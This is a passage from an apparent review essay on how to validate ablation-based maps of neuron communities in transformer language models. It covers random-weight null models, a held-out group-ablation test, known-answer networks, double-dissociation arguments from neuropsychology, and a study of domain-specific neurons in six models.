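In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) give a reason to test a map. For each kind of text, such as computer code or medical papers, they selected neurons in Mistral 7B by comparing average activation on that text with the average on general text. They measured how much these sets of neurons overlapped, did the same in a copy of the model with random weights, and found a similar pattern of overlaps in both. They found the same result in a vision transformer, using categories of image.

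Training shrank most of the extreme overlaps, especially between dissimilar categories, but similar categories, such as two collections of medical papers, kept or increased theirs. Pochinkov and colleagues take this persistence as evidence for a weak form of the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a random network already contains useful subnetworks. A simpler explanation is that similar texts share many tokens, so they produce similar activations in almost any network. The study used one random copy of each model and no formal test, and it scored neurons by activation rather than by ablation.

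Even so, the result means that finding groups of neurons that respond to similar inputs is not enough to show learned structure. Researchers should report how far a trained model exceeds an untrained one. This applies to ablation maps too, since Lange and colleagues found that much of the agreement between downstream measures was present before training.

A fixed damage threshold makes this comparison too easy for the trained model. An untrained language model gives every token a similar, tiny probability, so ablating any small group will barely change its predictions, and no community would reach a KL divergence of 0.7. It is fairer to compare real communities with shuffled ones within each network, then test whether the real communities' advantage is larger after training.

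*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares small language models with recordings of brain activity, describes its random-weight models as "a matched reference, not a permutation null". Comparing trained models with them tests whether training adds anything beyond the architecture and the tokenizer. Training changes nearly everything about a network, so a better result than a random network gives is only weak evidence for a particular map. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists milder ways to build a null model, including reinitialising a single block or using a partly trained checkpoint. An early checkpoint seems useful for ablation maps because its predictions already depend on the prompt.

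### New training runs and other ablations

Repeating a clustering on new prompts is straightforward, but comparing two training runs is harder because neuron 50 in one run does not correspond to neuron 50 in the other. If both models have the same vocabulary and receive the same prompts, their units' effect profiles list changes to the same outputs, so a researcher can pair each unit with the unit in the other run that has the most similar profile. The researcher can then check whether units that share a community in one run have partners that share one in the other. Using the same profiles for pairing and clustering would produce some agreement automatically, so the two steps should use different prompts.

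A mismatch would refute the claim that this architecture and training data usually produce those modules. The map of the first model could still be correct, because another run may divide the same work differently.

Agreement across ablation types is easier to check. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) selected the 0.1% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct that contributed most to each of several domains. Ablating a domain's neurons lowered accuracy in that domain more than in other domains, and more than ablating another domain's neurons did. This held in every domain under zero, mean and counterfactual ablation. The result shows that domain-specific damage can persist when the replacement value changes, but it does not confirm an unlabelled map, because the study used domain labels to choose the neurons. Counterfactual ablation needs matching prompts,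 so resample or optimal ablation could replace it when testing a map without labels.

### A held-out test for a map

A map that correctly identifies which units work together should help predict the effect of removing a new combination of units. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) provides a baseline that a useful map should improve on. Its method, COAR, ablates many random sets of components and fits a regression to predict the model's output based on which components were ablated. The regression gives each component one weight and adds up the effects, so it doesn't represent groups of components.

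The following design tests ten communities of 16 neurons each. The sizes are only an example, and the test needs no descriptions of the communities.

1. Build the map from single ablations on one set of prompts, then fix it.
2. Draw 2,000 random groups of ten from the 160 neurons, ignoring the community boundaries.
3. Ablate every neuron and every group on 1,000 new prompts. Record the damage Δ, which is the average fall in the gap between the logits of the model's original top two tokens.
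4. Use 1,000 of the groups to fit the model below, and predict the damage from the other 1,000.
5. Repeat step 4 with 99 maps whose members have been shuffled within each layer.

For a group S, the predicted damage is

Σ Δ(i) + Σ w_g × n_g(n_g − 1)/2 + v × (number of other pairs)

The first sum adds the damage from each neuron alone. In the second, n_g is the number of the ten neurons that belong to community g, so n_g(n_g − 1)/2 is the number of pairs from that community. The weight w_g is the typical interaction between two of its members, and v is the typical interaction between neurons from different communities. The regression estimates only 11 weights, and it estimates the same number for every shuffled map, so the real map has no advantage from extra flexibility.

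Suppose a test group has four neurons from one community and six from six others. The damage from each alone is 0.05, so the single effects add up to 0.5. If w_g is 0.1 for the first community and v is zero, the six pairs among its four neurons add 0.6, and the map predicts 1.1. If the actual damage is 1.2, the map is off by 0.1 and the simple sum is off by 0.7. A shuffled map that puts the four neurons in different communities would do no better than the sum. If the real map has a smaller average squared error than all 99 shuffled maps, the p-value is 1/100.

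The restriction to 160 neurons is necessary so that random groups include neurons from the same community. A random group of ten from the 160 contains about four pairs from the same community. If the researcher drew from all the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, only about one group in 680 would contain such a pair, even if every neuron belonged to a community of 16. The whole test takes about 2.2 million runs, or 36 minutes at 1,000 runs per second.

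A map can outperform the shuffled maps even if its boundaries aren't real. To check the boundaries, the researcher can fit a rival model without communities, in which the interaction between two neurons is proportional to the similarity of their effect profiles. If this model predicts as well as the map, the neurons may lie along a gradient that the algorithm has cut into pieces. The pair terms would fit poorly if damage appeared only when nearly all of a community was removed. In that case, the researcher can give each number of removed members its own weight.

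*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) reports the closest existing experiment. Tomaszewski planted critical units, backups and complementary pairs in an artificial network that was not a transformer, then trained a predictor on ablation results without including these roles in the data. Across 30 new versions of the network, raising the number of pair ablations from 4 to 56 cut the average error on unseen ablations from 0.0335 to 0.0148 and raised the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings from 0.63 to 0.88.

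In a separate control, Tomaszewski shuffled which result went with which ablation, and the predictor's error rose from 0.0138 to 0.0740. The predictor had therefore learned about specific units, not just the usual amount of damage. It recovered backups well but did not reliably recover complementary pairs. Its predictions were no better overall for choosing changes to the network than a simpler method based on the recorded effects, which did well wherever interactions mattered little. A test of a map should therefore always compare it with the simple sum.

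### Networks with known answers

Communities explained about 10% of the prompts in Llama. Without a positive control (a case where researchers already know the right answer), we can't tell how many of the other prompts involve small groups that the method missed.

Tracr is a tool that turns short programs into transformer weights, so researchers know where every step of the computation happens. Mondorf and colleagues used it to test their search for subnetworks, which recovered every neuron in the compiled programs for copying, reversing and swapping. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) correctly separated all the attention components in the circuit from the rest in four other compiled programs.

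Both methods determine whether a component belongs to one circuit, rather than dividing the components into groups. Each compiled model also performs only one task, so it has no second circuit to distinguish from the first. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) adds that results on compiled models may not carry over to ordinary ones. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made the test more realistic by training transformers to follow a chosen circuit while preventing other components from affecting the output. They used these models to score circuit discovery methods.

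Another option is to train an ordinary transformer on a task whose steps are known, as Lepori and colleagues did with two arithmetic tasks. In both tasks, the model must compute the remainder of a number a. It must also compute the remainder of b in the first task and of c in the second. For each remainder, they trained a mask to find the weights that compute it, then ablated those weights.

| Ablated circuit | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 |
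|---|---|---|
| Shared remainder, found on task 1 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Shared remainder, found on task 2 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Remainder that only task 1 needs | 3.2% | 28.1% |
| Remainder that only task 2 needs | 48% | 4.8% |

The pattern is right, but ablating what only one task needs still did a lot of damage to the other. Training the masks also required the value of each remainder, which would not be available in a search without labels. Knowing the steps of a task also does not show how a network performs it. In another experiment, the task was a² − b², which a network could also compute as (a + b)(a − b). Only analysis of the trained model showed that it used the first form.

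Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, divided the neurons into equal blocks before training and rewarded the network for keeping its squared weight inside them. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition perfectly with completely separate blocks. In an image classifier, one block was both necessary and sufficient for recognising deer. When they instead used spectral clustering to split an ordinary classifier into two clusters, only 60% of the squared weight stayed inside the clusters, compared with 50% by chance.

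No one seems to have scored an unlabelled clustering of ablation effects on any of these transformers. The nearest test used small fully connected networks that steer an agent through a grid. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, penalised long connections during training until separate modules for different directions of movement were visible in the weights. The standard Louvain algorithm still split some of those modules incorrectly. A modified version raised the average share of connection weight inside modules by 16.8%. It also raised the agreement between weight-based and activity-based groupings by 33.7%, though this compares two clusterings with each other, not with a planted answer.

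The networks that Golechha and colleagues trained would make a good positive control for ablation maps. A researcher could scramble the order of the neurons, cluster them by their ablation effects and compare the clusters with the planted blocks using the adjusted Rand index. Repeating the test on networks trained with progressively weaker rewards, until the blocks held little more of the squared weight than expected by chance, would show how weak a division the method can still detect.

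## What causal tests leave open and what meaning adds

The argument for calling a community a module has four steps:

1. Removing the group changes a certain set of predictions, so the group is necessary for them.
2. Keeping the group and removing the other units in the same layers preserves those predictions, so the group is sufficient.
3. Comparable groups rarely pass both tests, so chance does not explain the result.
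4. Therefore, the group is a real part of the model's computation.

Well-controlled experiments can establish the first three. The fourth follows only if every group of units that passes these tests is a real part. That is trivially true if a "real part" is any group that affects the predictions. It is much less certain if a real part must also have a boundary that comes from the model, so that adding or dropping a unit would make the description worse.

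### Several groups can pass the same tests

Suppose three units, A, B and C, each add 1 to a score, and the model makes its usual prediction whenever the score is at least 2. A and B together are sufficient because they reach 2 without C, and necessary because C alone reaches only 1. The other two pairs pass both tests for the same reasons. The full set of three also passes, while random units from elsewhere in the network fail. With five such units and a threshold of 3, ten different groups of three pass.

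The six Llama neurons that promote words after "an" come close to this. Keeping only neurons 5 and 14 preserved the predictions, while keeping only the other four made them worse, but not quite enough to meet the threshold for damage. With a slightly lower threshold, the pair would look both necessary and sufficient within the group, so the tests would not show whether the module has two members or six.

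Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, exhaustively searched small networks for possible explanations of how they work. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that always gave the right output. For each of these, they found an average of 535.8 consistent ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR.

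Many of the 85 may be close variants, since adding a harmless neuron to a working subnetwork gives another working subnetwork. The search tested only sufficiency, and a necessity test might have ruled some out. Still, the median number of explanations (each a subnetwork together with a reading) rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers went from two neurons each to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. Language models are far larger than these networks and learn far more tasks, so it is hard to say which trend would dominate.

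The 85 subnetworks are a problem for any map, but the 535.8 readings matter only if the map has to say what each neuron means. This is one reason to leave interpretation out of a map for as long as possible.

One reply, which Méloux and colleagues take seriously, is that an explanation only has to predict and control the model's behaviour. Physicists, for example, use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. A stricter reply is that an explanation must also account for the components it leaves out. Choosing the smallest subnetwork is not enough, because sparsity did not single out one explanation in the experiments by Méloux and colleagues.

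A practical response for an ablation map is to report what the passing groups have in common. In the first example, "any two of these three units are enough" describes the result better than any one of the three pairs does.

### Selective damage without separate modules

Neuropsychologists have long debated a similar inference from double dissociations, in which one injury impairs one task but spares another, and a second injury does the reverse. The traditional conclusion is that the brain has a separate module for each task.

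In *Double dissociation without modularity*, Plaut (1995) challenged this conclusion with a network that pronounces words via their meanings. It had no component reserved for concrete or abstract words, but damage to it could impair either kind more than the other. According to *Commentary on Thomas*, the concrete words had more features of meaning, so they made better use of the network's recurrent connections and depended less on its feed-forward connections. Damaging the feed-forward connections therefore hurt abstract words more, and damaging the recurrent ones hurt concrete words more.

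In *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) repeated the experiment with a simpler network that had one set of units for spelling and one for meaning. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each, and randomly removed 10% to 80% of the connections of one type. When they damaged the connections from spelling to meaning, most of the 100 networks did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Damaging the connections among the meaning units produced only concrete deficits.

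Part of this result is chance variation. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* attributes the apparent dissociations in another network to the tails of a bell curve. With enough random lesions, a few will happen to hurt one kind of word more than another. Matched controls and new prompts protect an ablation study from mistaking these chance differences for real dissociations.

They do not protect it from the other part. The two types of connection differ on average, and that difference would persist however often someone repeated the experiment, so separating them in an ablation map would be correct. But it would be a mistake to call one the abstract-word module and the other the concrete-word module, because both help to process every word. The objection therefore applies more to the names of the groups than to the division itself.

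In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria defends a version of the traditional inference. He argues that damage to a fully distributed network produces only single dissociations if the network is large enough that individual neurons don't act as modules, and if the comparison controls for confounds such as how often each item appeared in training. Without such controls, damage to a network with no modules can produce a strong double dissociation between common irregular items and rare regular ones. He considers Plaut's result consistent with his view and the dispute mainly about terminology, presumably because the two types of connection could themselves count as modules.

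Bullinaria also describes a false double dissociation that could easily occur in ablation studies. If two tasks use the same units, mild damage might leave accuracy at 80% on task 1 and 50% on task 2, while severe damage leaves it at 20% and 40%. The mild lesion seems to affect mainly task 2 and the severe lesion mainly task 1, but the severe lesion did more harm to both. To rule this out, a researcher has to compare the two lesions on each task. Ablating each community should harm its own predictions more than ablating the other community does.

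Even passing that check does not guarantee the right modules. Chater and Ganis (1991) argue that the usual interpretation of double dissociations can be entirely misleading, even for a modular system. Chater concludes that double dissociations cannot serve as a general rule for discovering structure, and that each case needs to be judged alongside other evidence.

### Lesions in a microprocessor

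A computer chip is a useful test case because engineers know what its modules are. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, as it started three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They disabled each of the 3,510 transistors, one at a time, by forcing it on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors each stopped two games when disabled, and 186 stopped only one.

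The chip's transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that a game may or may not need before its first frame. None is dedicated to a particular game, so it would be a mistake to call any of the 186 a "Donkey Kong transistor".

This is a strong objection to naming a part after the behaviour that its removal disrupts, but a weaker objection to a map based on many prompts. Suppose one game in ten needs a certain operation during start-up. If we test three random games, there is a 24% chance that exactly one needs it, which would make the transistors involved look specialised for that game. With 100 games, the chance is about 0.03%.

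More games could also improve the groups. With three games and a yes-or-no outcome, a transistor can have only eight effect profiles, far too few to separate the chip's modules. With 100 varied games, the transistors of one adder might share a distinctive profile, and clustering might find them without anyone knowing what an adder is. Jonas and Kording did not try this, but they suggest controlling exactly which instructions the processor executes, so that a lesion study could isolate a single operation.

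### Prompts that nobody tested

A causal result applies only to the inputs it was tested on. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists common gaps between evidence and claims, including one where researchers measure sensitivity on some prompts and then write as if the mechanism worked everywhere.

If a group passes a test on all of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts, we can be 95% confident that it would fail on less than about 0.3% of prompts from the same source. This bound doesn't apply to other sources, so a group that passes on encyclopaedia articles might fail on computer code or casual conversation.

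New kinds of text can also change where the boundaries between modules should be. If two mechanisms always operate together on one kind of text, they will have similar effect profiles there and an algorithm will merge them, but they may separate on another kind. This doesn't make the first map wrong, but researchers should state which prompts it covers.

### Where meaning enters a label-free search

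*Position* (2026), whose full title calls on interpretability researchers to disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims, gives examples of assumptions that often go unstated, such as that the outcome measure reflects the property of interest and that single neurons are the right units. Searching without labels also requires these assumptions, and human judgement about what matters can influence several of the choices.

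The first is the choice of prompts, which determines whether a behaviour is common enough to appear in the Llama graph. The graph connects two neurons only if they were influential together on at least five of ten million prompts. A behaviour that appears less than once in two million prompts therefore cannot produce an edge by itself, even if users care about it a great deal.

The result of a causal test also depends on the outcome measure. KL divergence depends only on probabilities, so replacing "guilty" with "innocent" counts the same as replacing "big" with "large" if the probabilities are the same. Giving the first change more weight relies on meaning. Treating the two equally avoids labels, but it is still a decision that differences in meaning should not affect the score. In the microprocessor study, the outcome was whether the game's first frame appeared, so a lesion that produced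 the wrong colours could count as harmless.

The third is which candidates to test and which settings to use. Wang ablated only one of the five communities of heads in GPT-2 small because earlier work had shown what that community's main heads do. Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of their transistors to six patterns, a number they chose by hand because it gave the most interpretable results.

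Once researchers fix the prompts and the outcome measure, the amount that removing a group changes a prediction is a fact about the model, not a product of such choices. But two careful researchers could make different choices and describe the same model's structure differently.

### Labelled tasks in six models

Labels let a researcher test whether a model's parts correspond to categories that people already use. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* did this for 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The researchers sorted the tasks into four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each domain is associated with a different network in the human brain.

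Every task consisted of pairs of prompts with different right answers. For example, one prompt might be "The keys on the table", which calls for "are", and the other "The key on the table", which calls for "is". For each neuron, the researchers used the gradient estimate to predict how far the gap between the two answers' logits would shrink if the neuron's activation were replaced with its value from the other prompt. A neuron scores highly if its activation differs between the prompts and the model's answer is sensitive to that activation. They summed the scores over all the pairs in a task and selected the top 0.1% of neurons, which was between 1,311 and 2,523, depending on the model.

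They then tested each task's neurons on the other 45 tasks by replacing the neurons' activations with values from the alternative version of the prompt. The table shows the average fall in accuracy.

| Domain | Tasks | Own neurons, other tasks in the domain | Own neurons, tasks in other domains | Other domains' neurons, tasks in this domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
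| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0% | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

For language, the fall in other domains was just under 0.5%. The last column addresses Bullinaria's false double dissociation by showing that, on average, performance on each domain's tasks falls more when that domain's own neurons are lost than when other domains' neurons are lost. The differences for social reasoning were not statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.15), so the evidence for a separate social domain is weaker.

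The results were fairly similar across the six models. The researchers ranked pairs of tasks by how many neurons they shared and compared the rankings between models using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.70, which means that two pairs of tasks came in the same order in both models about 85% of the time. For the ablation effects, the average was 0.59, or about 80%.

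The damage depends heavily on the replacement value. In Qwen2.5-32B, the figure for language was 19.6% with values from the alternative prompt, 8.5% with zeros and 6.2% with means. Values from the alternative prompt remove information and also push the model towards the wrong answer. Three of the eight language tasks test agreement between a determiner and a noun ("this hat", "these hats"), so some of the "other" tasks are close variants.

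The domains are not sharply divided. Two tasks in the same domain shared only about 23% of their selected neurons on average, compared with about 6% for tasks in different domains. When the researchers selected the top 5% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B instead of the top 0.1%, the damage to other domains rose from about 2% to 17%, compared with 43% within the domain.

A 2023 study found a similar pattern in pre-trained transformers. Many neurons specialised in one function, and neurons with the same function clustered together. Perturbing a cluster strongly affected its function. The study also found that the grouping settled early in training, before the roles of individual neurons did. The 2026 study examined only finished models, so it could not test when the grouping settles.

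### Whose categories are they?

The 2026 study also clustered the 46 tasks by how many neurons they shared, without using the domain labels. The four groups matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78. Clustering the tasks by similarity of wording gave at most 0.39. GPT-2 small, which fails nearly all the reasoning tasks, showed only a division between language and everything else. These controls make it unlikely that the result comes only from the wording of the prompts or from the method.

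The researchers chose tasks to represent four domains and then asked for four groups, so the results do not show that these domains are the model's own categories. Their significance tests compared the domain labels with randomly shuffled labels. The tests show that the domain labels fit better than random ones, but another set of labels might fit as well or better.

Suppose a model has separate neurons for producing numbers and for producing words, but no division between formal and social reasoning. A researcher tests it on arithmetic problems with numerical answers and on social questions with verbal answers. The arithmetic tasks share one group of neurons, the social tasks share another, and ablating one group damages the tasks that use it while sparing the rest. A model that did divide the two kinds of reasoning would give the same results. To tell the two models apart, the researcher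 would need formal problems with verbal answers and social questions with numerical ones.

This explanation does not fit the 2026 study well, because two of its four logic tasks and several of its code tasks have answers in words, but other explanations might. Seven of the nine physical tasks and three of the nine social ones give two worked examples before the question. If tasks in this format share unusually many neurons across the two domains, format accounts for some of the overlap within each domain. *Commentary on Thomas* criticises the same step in neuropsychology, where researchers infer separate modules from a double dissociation between "experimenter-defined categories".

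A stronger test would build communities from ordinary text and then check whether they follow the four domains. The closest available evidence, from Shilov and colleagues' communities in Llama, suggests they might not. The largest type was common phrases, such as "each other", which none of the 46 tasks is designed to test. The two studies used different models and prompts, and a language model named the types, so the results don't contradict each other. But they show how much the categories in a map can depend on where the search begins.

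### Can a part be identified without saying what it does?

Some researchers would establish structure before interpreting it. One argument for this order is that a map of the structure can predict the effects of new ablations without interpreting its parts, and researchers can test those predictions without agreeing on an interpretation. Interpretations are also harder to specify. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), they depend on the chosen level of abstraction, so one circuit can have several, and every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself.

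The microprocessor is an encouraging precedent. The people who reverse-engineered it photographed the chip, identified the transistors and traced their connections. The resulting simulation could run the games. Jonas and Kording call this wiring map a crucial first step, although it did not explain how the chip processes information.

The opposing view is that nobody can identify a part without knowing its function. A set of transistors is an adder because its output is the sum of its inputs. Another set might be necessary for exactly the same games without being an adder. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist studies a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and correctly finds that the video card is necessary for the display. By the end she has a map of which parts are necessary for what, but she still doesn't know how a computer works. Jonas and Kording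 note that anyone who already knew that processors contain adders could have looked for them.

This view can also explain why some boundaries are better than others, by describing what a group does. In the example with three units, the best group is all three because they all take part in a vote that needs two of them.

Much of the disagreement about function comes from using the word for two different things: how a part's outputs depend on its inputs, and what those inputs and outputs represent. Researchers can establish the first without interpretation. Jonas and Kording discuss one standard for this, which is whether we could describe a part's inputs and outputs well enough to replace it with an artificial one. For a transformer, a researcher could fit a simple formula to a community's inputs and outputs, substitute the formula for the community, and check the predictions on new prompts.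 This test is more demanding than ablation because it requires an account of what the community computes, but it still doesn't require labels for what the inputs and outputs represent.

Labels are most useful for prompts and models that a study did not cover. The label "these neurons promote words that begin with a vowel sound after 'an'" predicts what should happen with a noun that never appeared in the data. It also helps researchers look for similar neurons in another model, where the neurons are numbered differently and may lie in different layers. Testing these predictions can show that the label is incomplete. Removing the "an" neurons made little difference in some set phrases, which the label did not predict.
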